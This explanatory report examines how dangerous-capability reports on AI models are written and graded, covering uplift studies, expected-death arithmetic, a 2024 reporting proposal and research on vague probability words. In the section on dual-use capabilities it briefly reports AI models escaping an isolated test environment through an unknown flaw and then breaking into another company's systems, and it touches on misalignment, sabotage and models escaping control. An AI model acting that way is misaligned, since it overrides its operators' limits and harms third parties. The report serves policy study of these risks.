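# Standardising reports of dangerous AI capabilities: what they should contain and what "high" severity means

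## What a dangerous-capability report is, and what severity means

A dangerous-capability report, or capability report for short, describes what harmful things an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, how the model was tested for them, and what follows from the results. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind write many of these reports about their own models, and outside evaluators and government institutes write others. The reports usually cover biology, where a model might help someone make and release a pathogen, and computer security, where a model might break into systems or help someone else do it.

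Dangerous-capability reports have no common format. Each developer chooses its own tests, thresholds and severity labels, so "high" can mean a very different amount of harm in one report than in another. Standardising the reports requires settling what they must contain, why the labels mislead, and how developers, evaluators and governments could agree on numbers to define them.

### Dual-use capabilities

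Most of the capabilities at issue are dual-use, meaning they can serve both useful and seriously harmful ends. For example, a model that can work out why a virus culture failed saves time for a team developing a vaccine, and would save as much time for someone who meant to release the virus.

In computer security, the standard case is finding flaws in software. The skill lets defenders repair flaws, but it also lets attackers break in if they find the flaws first. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 repairs. It also describes OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and had then broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.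 Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that blocking harmful use of this skill can also slow the tools that find flaws before attackers do.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) found no standard definition of "dual-use" for AI and two conflicting ones elsewhere. US export rules use the term for items with both commercial and military or weapons-proliferation applications, while other writers use it for anything with beneficial and harmful purposes. The paper's own proposal borrows from a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order's definition covered high performance at tasks that pose "a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological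 or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. That definition depends almost entirely on how "serious" is interpreted, and many of the experts interviewed for the paper independently called such definitions too vague. Vagueness could lead a company afraid of liability to report everything and flood the recipients, or a company unsure of its legal protection to report too little.

### Four documents

The first document most readers see is the public model report, also called a system card or model card, which the developer writes and publishes with a new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a model card broadly, as useful information about a model, such as its purpose, training data, test performance or safety features, so dangerous capabilities may fill only part of it. The findings are often comparisons between models. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and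 Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that both models match or beat the earlier Claude Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests. Such a comparison shows which model is stronger, but not what damage someone could do with it.

A company-wide risk report covers everything a developer is running at a given date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some it uses only internally. The report describes the threats, the test evidence and the safeguards, and gives an assessment of the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. Anthropic's specialists draft it, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, and it then goes to the board and a separate oversight trust. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the public gets a redacted version. Because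 of its wider scope, the report can include facts that testing a model would not reveal. For instance, the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) was the source of The Next Web's headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public does. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, received non-public material when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) on the danger that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe "very low", but METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The label alone should therefore not reassure anyone, although a weak argument for a low rating is not in itself evidence of high risk.

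Other reports go to a government in confidence. A developer or an independent researcher writes them, and the purpose, as O'Brien and colleagues describe it, is to give the people who could mount a defence as much time as possible before the capability becomes public knowledge. The European Union has a related filing. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send a "Safety and Security Model Report" to the AI Office, the EU's regulator, before they put a model on the market. Its name makes it easy to confuse with the system card that customers download, which is a separate document. Reporting channels also vary by subject. According to War on the Rocks, a national security publication, companies and governments have fairly developed structures for sharing information on cyberattacks but no pre-established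 ones for biological risks from AI.

An incident report concerns something that has already happened. The company involved usually writes it, for a regulator, for those affected or for the public. Deadlines can be short. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the EU rules give a developer two days to report that its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) is a voluntary, public example. It covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and biological misuse. People disagree about who should receive such reports. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents of its own, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pressed the company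 on which events it had disclosed to any government body, affected party or the public. The Hugging Face break-in shows that the categories can overlap, since it began as a capability test and ended as an incident.

### From a test score to harm

A test score is evidence that a model has a capability. That capability may give a particular person uplift, that person may attempt an attack, and the attack may cause harm, including deaths. Evidence about one of these steps is only weak evidence about the next.

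According to Anthropic's February report, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 48% on a virology test with images, on which human experts score 22.1%. The claim that the model is good at practical virology is an inference from that score. The questions may have leaked into its training data, which would inflate the score. The score may also understate the model's ability, since performance varies a good deal with the prompts, tools and time that testers give it.

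Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists uplift studies among the urgent needs in biological and chemical security. Measuring uplift requires a baseline, which is the set of tools or people the tester compares the model's help with. Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the internet group an average score of 25% and the Claude group 63%, give or take 13 points. Anthropic reports this as an uplift of 2.53 times, slightly below the 2.8 threshold it had set for stricter safeguards, though it applied those safeguards anyway. All the plans contained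 critical failures.

The size of the uplift depends on the baseline. Participants with a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42% in the same kind of trial. For people who already have that model, the uplift from Opus 4 is 63 divided by 42, or 1.5 times. The "2.5 times" figure is also correct, but a report that gives it without its baseline is incomplete.

A model that helps people plan a weapon also won't necessarily help them build one. CSIS compares two findings. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that model access had no significant effect on finishing a multi-stage task. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't establish an upper limit on what newer ones can do.

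How much any of this matters depends on the actor. CSIS compares an actor's money, skill, materials and access to a partly built ladder. AI adds rungs, and the harmful act becomes feasible when the ladder reaches the height of a gate. In August 2026 researchers reported that they had used AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made nearly 300 of them and recovered 16 that worked. The project needed experts, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive screening. A novice with the same model would still lack most of what such a project requires, whereas a well-equipped laboratory might lack very little. CSIS stresses that the gate's height measures only how difficult an act is, and a fairly easy act can do much more damage than a hard one.

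Someone must then attempt an attack. Capability tests don't measure how likely that is, and there is little historical evidence to go on. Anthropic notes that terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons have been rare, with limited casualties. The last step, from attempt to harm, depends on the pathogen or target and on how fast defenders respond. In computer security the chain can be shorter, because the entire operation takes place online and a model can carry out much of it by itself.

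A label may describe any link in this chain. In its February report, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 showed "high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge", which is a statement about capability. Experts who put questions to the earlier Opus 4 noted "substantially increased risk" in parts of the path to a weapon, which is closer to uplift. The overall risk from known chemical and biological weapons, counting safeguards, is rated "very low but not negligible". These three descriptions do not contradict one another, but a journalist who used any one of them as the headline would mislead readers. The "High" and "Critical" labels in company safety frameworks mostly fall near the capability end of the chain.

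### Severity, likelihood and expected deaths

Severity is how much harm results if the harmful event happens. Likelihood is the probability that it happens in a stated period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of the two, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Expected deaths are the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its deaths:

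expected deaths = p₁ × d₁ + p₂ × d₂ + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a given year there may be a small attack, a large attack or neither, and that releasing a model makes each kind of attack somewhat more likely.

| Outcome in one year | Deaths | Probability without the model | Probability with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack | 50 | 2% | 3% |
| Large attack | 20,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
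| Expected deaths | | 1 + 20 = 21 | 1.5 + 24 = 25.5 |

The model adds 4.5 expected deaths a year. Four of them come from the large attack, although its probability rose by only 0.02 percentage points. The small attack adds half a death, with a rise of one percentage point. A report that covered only the likelier attack would miss most of the risk. The total of 25.5 expected deaths a year is an average rather than a forecast, since nobody dies in nearly 97 years out of 100 in this example. A reader who cares about the worst case therefore needs the separate rows as well as the total.

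Some reports already use this reasoning but omit the starting figures. Anthropic's February report argues that if sabotage by AI systems raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe. The arithmetic is sound, but it gives only a ratio, which nobody can convert into expected deaths without knowing the initial likelihood of the catastrophe.

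In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assigned probabilities to different levels of severity for 24 AI risks over the five years to late 2030. Assuming no additional AI-specific safeguards, their average estimates gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The study cautions that these averages summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Even so, this format has an advantage over a single word such as "high", because it separates how bad an outcome would be from how likely it is, and a critic can dispute either one.

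### Why labels do not add up

Low, medium, high and critical are ordered categories, which rank severity without fixing the distance between levels. High is worse than medium, but it could be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on goals their makers did not intend) as "low rather than very low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents. Readers can't tell from these labels whether the estimated risk doubled or rose fiftyfold.

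Deaths can be added and averaged because one death counts the same wherever it occurs. People often try to do the same with severity labels by numbering the levels from 1 to 4, but this isn't valid, because the ranking then depends on the numbers chosen. Suppose one model has a low finding and a critical finding, and another has a medium and a high. Their scores are 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so they tie. If the four levels instead stood for 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 deaths, the first model would total 5,005 and the second 550.

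Combining likelihood words causes the same problem. In its August report, Anthropic concludes that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. It supports this with four claims, two worded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Readers have to take the step from those claims to "very unlikely" on trust. To check it, they would need probabilities and some account of how far the four lines of evidence overlap.

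A label needs an anchor, which is a number or reference event that fixes its meaning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses COVID-19 as the anchor for novel biological and chemical weapons, and is concerned with those whose consequences could be comparable or worse. The company's February report cites an estimate that the pandemic caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths. The anchor fixes only severity, and the February report rates the same threat "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" without giving a probability for it.

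## A 2024 proposal for one standard of reporting and triage

In June 2024, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a single route for reporting dangerous AI capabilities to the people able to act on the reports. They interviewed 66 experts from governments, AI companies, think tanks and universities, revising the design as they went. They modelled it loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the computer security practice of telling those who can fix a software flaw before telling the public. The plan covers only US companies and the US government, but its suggestions for a common report and a shared grading scale could apply anywhere.

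### From finder to defender

A report starts with a finder, whoever first notices the capability. This could be the developer's own staff, a hired evaluator such as METR, a government tester or an independent researcher. The finder reports to a coordinator, a central office that sorts incoming reports (triage) and forwards the important ones to defenders, who can reduce the harm. For a biological finding, the defenders might include the Department of Health and Human Services and companies that make DNA to order. If a model might escape human control, the main defender is probably its developer, who can shut it down.

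Defenders would join working groups, one for each type of risk, each led by a government agency. The President and the National Security Council would take over coordination for very severe and urgent threats. This arrangement gives defenders more time only if potential attackers don't know about the capability or can't access a model that has it.

The proposal estimates that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually. At first, most reports would come from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. Even with 1,000 reports, each employee would handle only about 67 a year. Deciding which reports are urgent would be harder, because the science of testing is immature and staff would have to rely on their own judgement.

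This route was meant to solve several problems. Companies had reasons to keep quiet, since a report might leak trade secrets, damage their reputation or prompt action by a regulator. Testers could face prosecution if a model inferred classified nuclear information, and confirming some capabilities might itself be a crime. Company employees had no whistleblower protection, and outsiders had no obvious office to send their findings to. If a hired evaluator and a developer disagreed about the severity of a finding, there was no clear way to settle it.

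The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already received some test results but was not set up to share them widely with other agencies. No agency was clearly responsible for newer risks such as deception by AI models.

O'Brien and colleagues also identify an evaluation gap. Experts had not agreed on which capabilities are dangerous, no public standard specified which tests to run, and a test built for one company's model could be hard to use on another's. They do not try to close this gap, but assume that testing will improve.

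### Recommendation 4

The shared standard is the fourth of the paper's seven recommendations. O'Brien and colleagues want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop it with AI developers, security researchers and others. A body outside government, such as the industry's Frontier Model Forum, could lead the work instead. The group would agree on a common language for reports, so that they are consistent and include what decision-makers need. It would also agree on thresholds for escalation, so that company staff know what to report and officials know when to alert their superiors.

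The standard would have at least three parts:

1. The attributes of a capability that matter most for deciding what to do. The authors' examples are potential public impact and ease of exploitation.
2. The values that each attribute can take, with agreement on their rough order of magnitude.
3. The actions available, and the level of risk that triggers each one.

The proposal is modelled on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a scheme for software flaws whose four possible actions run from "Track" to "Act". For risk levels, it refers to the thresholds that governments promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to define. A coordinator would use the standard like a lookup table. For example, the table might give "Act" for a capability that has a high public impact and is easy to exploit, and a slower response for one that has the same impact but is hard to exploit. The proposal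 does not fill in the table.

The second part of the standard is the hardest to agree on. For example, O'Brien and colleagues note that some people might take a "high" capability to mean 10 expected deaths and others 1,000 or more. They still recommend non-numerical labels such as "low", "medium" and "high", as SSVC uses, but acknowledge that these leave a lot of room for disagreement.

They favour SSVC mainly because it helps people decide what to do. They prefer it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a numerical score, because CVSS has proved subjective and focuses too narrowly on technical severity. This is a good reason to build a scale around decisions, but it does little to justify leaving the labels undefined. A standard could keep the word "high" and define it as, say, 100 to 1,000 expected deaths. Agreement on the order of magnitude seems to require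 a numerical definition like this, but they propose no figures.

Expected deaths would also need some care, because ten expected deaths could mean an attack that is certain to happen and kills 10 people, or a 1% chance of one that kills 1,000. The two readers in the example might therefore have the same attack in mind and disagree only about its likelihood. The example also gives no time period, and 10 expected deaths a year is a very different claim from 10 over the whole time the model is in use.

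The plan does contain one figure that could help define "high". It calls for escalating threats of "hundreds or thousands of fatalities or more" to the President and the National Security Council. An official who takes "high" to mean 10 deaths would leave the matter with a working group, while one who takes it to mean 1,000 would escalate it.

The threshold is ambiguous because the proposal doesn't specify whether it means expected deaths or the toll if an attack succeeds. A 0.1% chance of an attack that kills 20,000 people amounts to 20 expected deaths, which is well below the threshold, while a toll of 20,000 is far above it.

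### What a report would contain

In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues list the information that each report should include, leaving the format and level of detail to whoever writes the standard:

- the name and address of the developer, or of the evaluator if it is a separate organisation
- an identifier for the model, ideally in a standard form
- an indication of how sensitive the information is
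- a full account of the tests for dual-use capabilities during training and before release, with their results, the scope of the testing and who took part
- current and planned safeguards, including up-to-date plans for responding to an incident
- the computing power behind the model, including training time, the number and type of chips, how they were connected, where they were and who provided them

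Some of these details, such as the identities of individual testers, need not be shared beyond the coordinator or the head of a working group. The paper also calls for penalties for inaccurate or missing reports, and a way to check that reports are complete.

The proposed reports leave out the model's architecture, its training data, and the techniques used to train and fine-tune it (train it further for a narrower purpose). This information is commercially sensitive, and a thief could use it to build a competing system. Keeping it from the agency also answers one of the companies' objections to reporting, which is that the agency might leak their secrets.

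The list has no field for severity. It does not cover how much harm the capability could do, how likely that harm is or who could cause it. The coordinator would have to use the test results to work out the two attributes named in Recommendation 4, public impact and ease of exploitation. The list doesn't specifically require a baseline either, so a developer could report how well people did with its model and leave out how well they did without it.

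### A biodesign tool in the process

The paper includes an imagined case in which a developer produces a new version of an AI tool for designing viruses. Only a small fraction of the designs from earlier versions worked, but the fraction has risen with each version. Forecasts in the scenario suggest that many more groups could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months and might release it openly. Knowledge of the capability then spreads in stages:

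| Stage | Who learns of the capability | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Academic biosecurity researchers | Find the capability and tell the developer |
| Report | The developer, then the coordinator | The developer reports if the law requires it; if it fails to report, the researchers can go to the coordinator themselves |
| Triage | The working group on AI and biology, led by the defence or health department | Receives the report from the coordinator |
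| Immediate response | Specialists in disease control, homeland security and nonproliferation | Check the finding in government laboratories and assess its effects |
| Longer-term response | DNA synthesis companies and outside researchers | Improve the screening of DNA orders, while agencies explore vaccines and may ask the developer to restrict access |

Nobody in the scenario grades the finding. If the researchers called it "high" and the standard did not tie that word to an amount of harm, two coordinators following the same procedure could handle the same report differently. One who took "high" to mean about 10 expected deaths might put the report under observation and return to it in six months, by which time other groups could have the tool. Another who took it to mean 1,000 would probably want a laboratory to check the finding at once.

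An anchor would also affect whether anyone sends a report. Because the tool improves gradually, each version looks only slightly more dangerous than the last, and a developer might reasonably conclude that little has changed. Several of the experts interviewed warned that small gains can accumulate this way without anyone raising an alarm. A threshold fixed in expected deaths would help because the developer would compare the tool with a constant level of harm instead of with its previous version.

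The decision to escalate is equally unclear. In a parallel scenario about computer security, the responsible agency finds a report "alarming" and takes it to the National Security Council. Nobody does so in the biological scenario, although the plan calls for escalation at hundreds of deaths and a new virus could kill far more people. The authors may simply have left that step out, but neither scenario includes a number that an official could use to decide which reports to pass upwards.

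The case also exposes a problem with the list of fields. The researchers brought out the capability partly by fine-tuning the tool, and a government laboratory would need to know how they did it to check the result. Yet fine-tuning techniques are among the details the proposal would keep out of reports. A workable standard would have to distinguish the developer's trade secrets from the methods its testers used.

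### The US reporting duty and its end

The proposal built on an existing reporting duty. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which supplied the paper's definition of dual-use, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing large, general-purpose models that might meet that definition. Companies had to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first gathered this information through a mandatory survey in January 2024.

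In September 2024 the department published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) to make the reports regular. A company planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ computational operations within six months would have had to notify BIS every quarter. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to notify BIS every quarter. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

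The draft would have standardised who reported and when, but it had no severity scale, and BIS would have set the detailed questions later. The amount of computing power, rather than a dangerous test result, would have triggered a report. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data, but BIS left those models to a separate survey, so the draft rule probably would not have covered the biodesign tool in the scenario.

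Quarterly reporting could also be slow. If a company discovered a capability just after a reporting date, the next notice might be three months away and the answers might come a month later. Those four months would be between a third and two-thirds of the warning time in the biodesign case. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published the 2024 proposal, raised the problem of sudden breakthroughs in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. It asked BIS to allow reports outside the quarterly schedule, accept voluntary reports from company staff and third parties, and bring together a group to write reporting standards. It also suggested that BIS could become the clearing house for this information.

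The duty ended before BIS could try these changes. The draft was still not final in mid-November 2024, according to the entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. President Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

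Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, who also co-wrote the proposal, had warned in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (2024) that the next administration might overturn the reporting duty or that the courts might strike it down. The duty rested on the Defense Production Act, whose information-gathering power the government had previously used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. The three wanted Congress to write the duty into law. Failing that, they suggested voluntary reports under written agreements limiting how agencies could use the information.

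Federal policy has since moved toward voluntary measures. A June 2026 order invites companies to submit models for government review before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Recommendation 4 does not depend on a legal duty, so NIST or an industry body could still write the standard for voluntary reports.

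## Experiments on what people understand by "likely" and "high risk"

Whoever writes a common standard for capability reports must decide how far to trust words such as "high" and "unlikely". O'Brien and colleagues' two readers, who understood "high" differently, were only an illustration, but researchers have measured the same kind of disagreement in intelligence work, climate science, psychiatry and the courts. Their research shows how widely readers can differ without noticing, though none of it concerns AI, so it can't show what readers take "high" to mean in a system card.

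### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent sat on the board responsible for the estimate. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The answer startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members what odds they had meant when they approved the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

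Some twenty specialists had worked on the draft and a committee of senior officials had revised it, yet nobody had noticed the disagreement. Nobody could tell from the agreed wording whether the board members held similar views about Yugoslavia but used the phrase differently, or whether some of them thought an attack four times as likely as others did.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to prevent a repeat by tying phrases to odds. They began with 11 phrases and attached a number to each, but soon decided that their evidence was too inexact for such fine distinctions. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and kept five bands:

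| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

They reserved "possible" for events to which nobody could assign odds, and banned modifiers such as "serious". Many colleagues ignored or laughed at the scheme, and Kent gave up hope of printing the table in every estimate. Other specialists had their own vocabularies; analysts of aerial photographs, for example, used "possible" roughly where Kent would have written "probable". Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

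Kent's bands would be of little use for catastrophic risks, because the lowest one goes down only to about 2%. An attack with a 1% chance of happening in a given year and one with a 0.001% chance both fall below it, yet if both would kill the same number of people, the first has a thousand times as many expected deaths. A vocabulary for AI catastrophes would need most of its terms to distinguish between very low probabilities, which ordinary English has the fewest words for.

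### The climate panel's phrases

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, adopted an official table of probability phrases, which Kent had been unable to do. In it, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the phrases that way. 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some of them slightly altered. For each sentence, they estimated the probability the panel had intended and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the sentence.

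One group saw no definitions. Another could click a button at any time to open the official table. The remaining volunteers saw a numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence, either the panel's own range or a narrower one.

Of those without definitions, only 3% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%. Access to the table raised this to 6%. In both groups, about half gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely above 10%, and so completely outside the official range. Across all the phrases, full agreement with the panel rose from 13% without the table to 19% with it. This is a demanding test, because a reader whose range went slightly over the boundary failed it, and most answers did overlap with the official range. But readers took every phrase to mean something too close to the middle of the scale, understating the high probabilities and overstating the low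 ones.

A glossary at the back of a capability report, then, would probably do little good, even for readers who consult it. Misreadings could matter a good deal. When Anthropic calls severe hidden misalignment "very unlikely", many readers may take that to mean a chance of more than one in ten, while the company may mean a far smaller chance.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) extended the work to 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of some 10,000 participants read the phrases as the IPCC intended, and 40% did so when they were also given the numbers. Printing the number therefore helps more than a glossary, but most participants still didn't read the phrases as intended. One of the researchers attributed part of the problem to readers'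 own opinions affecting how they interpreted the text.

Weber and Hilton, in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), found that the number people read into a probability word shifts with how severe the predicted event seems and how common they think it is. They also found strong effects of context that neither factor explained. This is a problem for any scale meant to cover several kinds of harm. A reader might take "unlikely" to mean one probability in a sentence about stolen passwords and another in a sentence about a pandemic, and compare the two without knowing that the meaning had changed.

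Numbers don't completely remove the effect of context. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%* (1999), gave people numerical forecasts and asked them to describe in words how certain the events seemed. The same number felt more or less certain depending on the context. A number at least makes the writer's claim definite, so another person can check it.

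### "High risk" in clinics and courts

Psychiatric staff routinely label patients low, medium or high risk. Gale, Hawley and Sivakumaran (2011), in *Classification of Risk in Psychiatry*, asked 252 mental-health professionals to apply those labels to 12 imaginary patients, each with a stated probability, from 0.0003% to 20%, of a bad outcome within a year. For a quarter of the participants, the outcome was a fatal assault on someone else. For the others, it was serious self-harm, losing a job or brief nausea from medication.

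Only 52% of participants used the labels in a consistent order. The rest gave at least one patient a higher label than another patient whose probability was greater. Gale and colleagues excluded their answers from the main analysis to ensure that the remaining participants had understood the task. Even among those who remained, one person reserved "high risk" of a fatal assault for a 20% chance, while another applied it to a chance of 1 in 20,000, a cut-off 4,000 times lower. This was the most extreme disagreement in the study, but for probabilities in the middle of the range, participants sometimes split almost equally between low, medium and high.

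Severity also affected the labels, but unevenly. Participants called a fatal assault "high risk" at a lower probability (typically 0.9%) than serious self-harm (4%). The typical cut-off for nausea was 2%, which was not significantly different from the cut-off for serious self-harm. Somebody who reads "high risk" in a patient's file can't tell whether the writer has already allowed for the severity of the outcome. A reader of a capability report has the same difficulty with "high", and may count severity twice or not at all.

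*Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?* (Hilton, Carter and colleagues, 2008) found similar disagreement among 60 forensic clinicians, who assess offenders for courts and secure hospitals. The words the clinicians used to rate one group of violent offenders also depended on which other group they compared it with. A developer that describes each new model by comparing it with the previous one risks the same distortion.

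Some US states can detain sex offenders after their prison sentences if a court finds them "likely" to reoffend. *How Likely Is "Likely To Reoffend" in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?* (Knighton, Murrie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed how the states define the word. Six treat it as "more likely than not", or above 50%. Others require "highly likely" or a similar phrase without giving a figure. Several reject percentages, and Texas gives jurors no definition.

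The researchers then questioned 153 Texas jurors who had just reached verdicts in 14 of these cases. They asked whether a man with a given chance of committing a new sex crime was "likely" to do so:

| Stated chance | Jurors who called it "likely" |
|---|---|
| 1% | 53.6% |
| 15% | 81.7% |
| 25% | 97.4% |
| 50% | 100% |

For comparison, Texas prosecutors charged 3.2% of released sex offenders with a new sex crime within about five years. More than half the jurors would therefore call a man who posed less risk than the average released offender "likely" to reoffend.

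The questions came in ascending order, which may have nudged jurors towards low answers. All 14 juries had also just voted to detain the man in their case. Jurors who had heard expert evidence of relatively low risk were the most willing to call a 1% chance "likely" (74% did, compared with 31% of those who had heard evidence of high risk). They may have been choosing a meaning of "likely" that fitted the decision they had already made. Knighton and colleagues suggest that jurors were thinking more about the seriousness of the crime than its probability, and that some may have struggled with the numbers.

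### One set of levels for many instruments

Courts and prisons estimate the chance of reoffending with scoring instruments, which add up facts such as age and past offences. Each instrument has its own categories, so "high" on one may correspond to "moderate" on another. Twelve researchers and instrument developers met in Washington in August 2014 to look for shared definitions, according to the CSG Justice Center's *A Common Language For Risk Assessments* (2014). *A Five-Level Risk and Needs System* (Hanson, Bourgon and colleagues, 2017) came out of this work and proposes a single set of levels for all the instruments.

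For each level, the system describes the people in it, how often they reoffend, what kind of supervision suits them and how much they can be expected to change. People at Level I have prospects much like those of people with no criminal record, while Level III describes the typical person in the correctional system. In the State of Minnesota's *Supervision Standards Table* (2026), people at Level V, the top level, have an average reoffending rate of 90%, with a range of 85% or higher. Staff check on them weekly and provide long, intensive programmes. Even with that help, the state expects their reoffending to stay above average, although some will move down to Level IV or III.

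An instrument's developer can look up how often people with each score reoffended and assign the matching level. "Level V" then means the same thing whichever instrument produced it. The level also comes with guidance on what staff should do, which the word "high" alone does not. A capability standard could copy this structure by giving each severity level a range of expected deaths, a description of typical cases and a response.

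Instruments that share a set of levels can still place the same person at different levels, because they are based on different facts. Kroner and Derrick (2022) point out that staff may use several instruments on one client and get conflicting results. The levels also measure only how often people reoffend, not how serious their offences are. A persistent shoplifter could be placed at Level V, far above someone with a small chance of committing murder.

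The larger obstacle to copying the system is the lack of data on AI-assisted attacks with mass casualties. Researchers have followed tens of thousands of released offenders, so they can check whether 90% of a group reoffends. A developer could adopt the same format, but without comparable records the numbers would rest on models and expert judgement.

### When a grid puts risks in the wrong order

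Many organisations combine a word for likelihood and a word for severity in a risk matrix, a grid that gives each combination a rating such as low, medium or high. The lookup table that O'Brien and colleagues proposed would be a risk matrix. In "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that these grids can rank risks in the wrong order even when everyone fills them in correctly.

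*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example from Cox that compares two fuel leaks under a US military standard. A leak that spills an ounce five times an hour is rated medium, and one that spills 10 pounds once a week is rated high. The leak rated medium loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the leak rated high.

The same thing can happen with deaths. In this invented grid, the rows give the probability of an attack within a year and the columns give the deaths it would cause:

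| | 10–100 deaths | 100–1,000 deaths | 1,000–10,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10–100%** | Low | Medium | High |
| **1–10%** | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **0.1–1%** | Low | Low | Low |

Suppose attack A has a 0.9% chance of happening and would kill 9,000 people, which gives 0.009 × 9,000 = 81 expected deaths. Attack B has a 2% chance and would kill 150, which gives 0.02 × 150 = 3 expected deaths. A is rated Low and B is rated Medium, so an official who worked down the list from the top would deal with B first, although A has 27 times as many expected deaths. The Low rating alone covers everything from 0.01 to 100 expected deaths, a problem called range compression.

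Choosing better ratings can't fix this. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 10% chance of 100 deaths both give 10 expected deaths, and risks with the same expected deaths form a curve that slopes downwards across the grid. The cells' edges are horizontal or vertical, so they can't follow the curve, and neighbouring cells inevitably contain risks from both sides of it.

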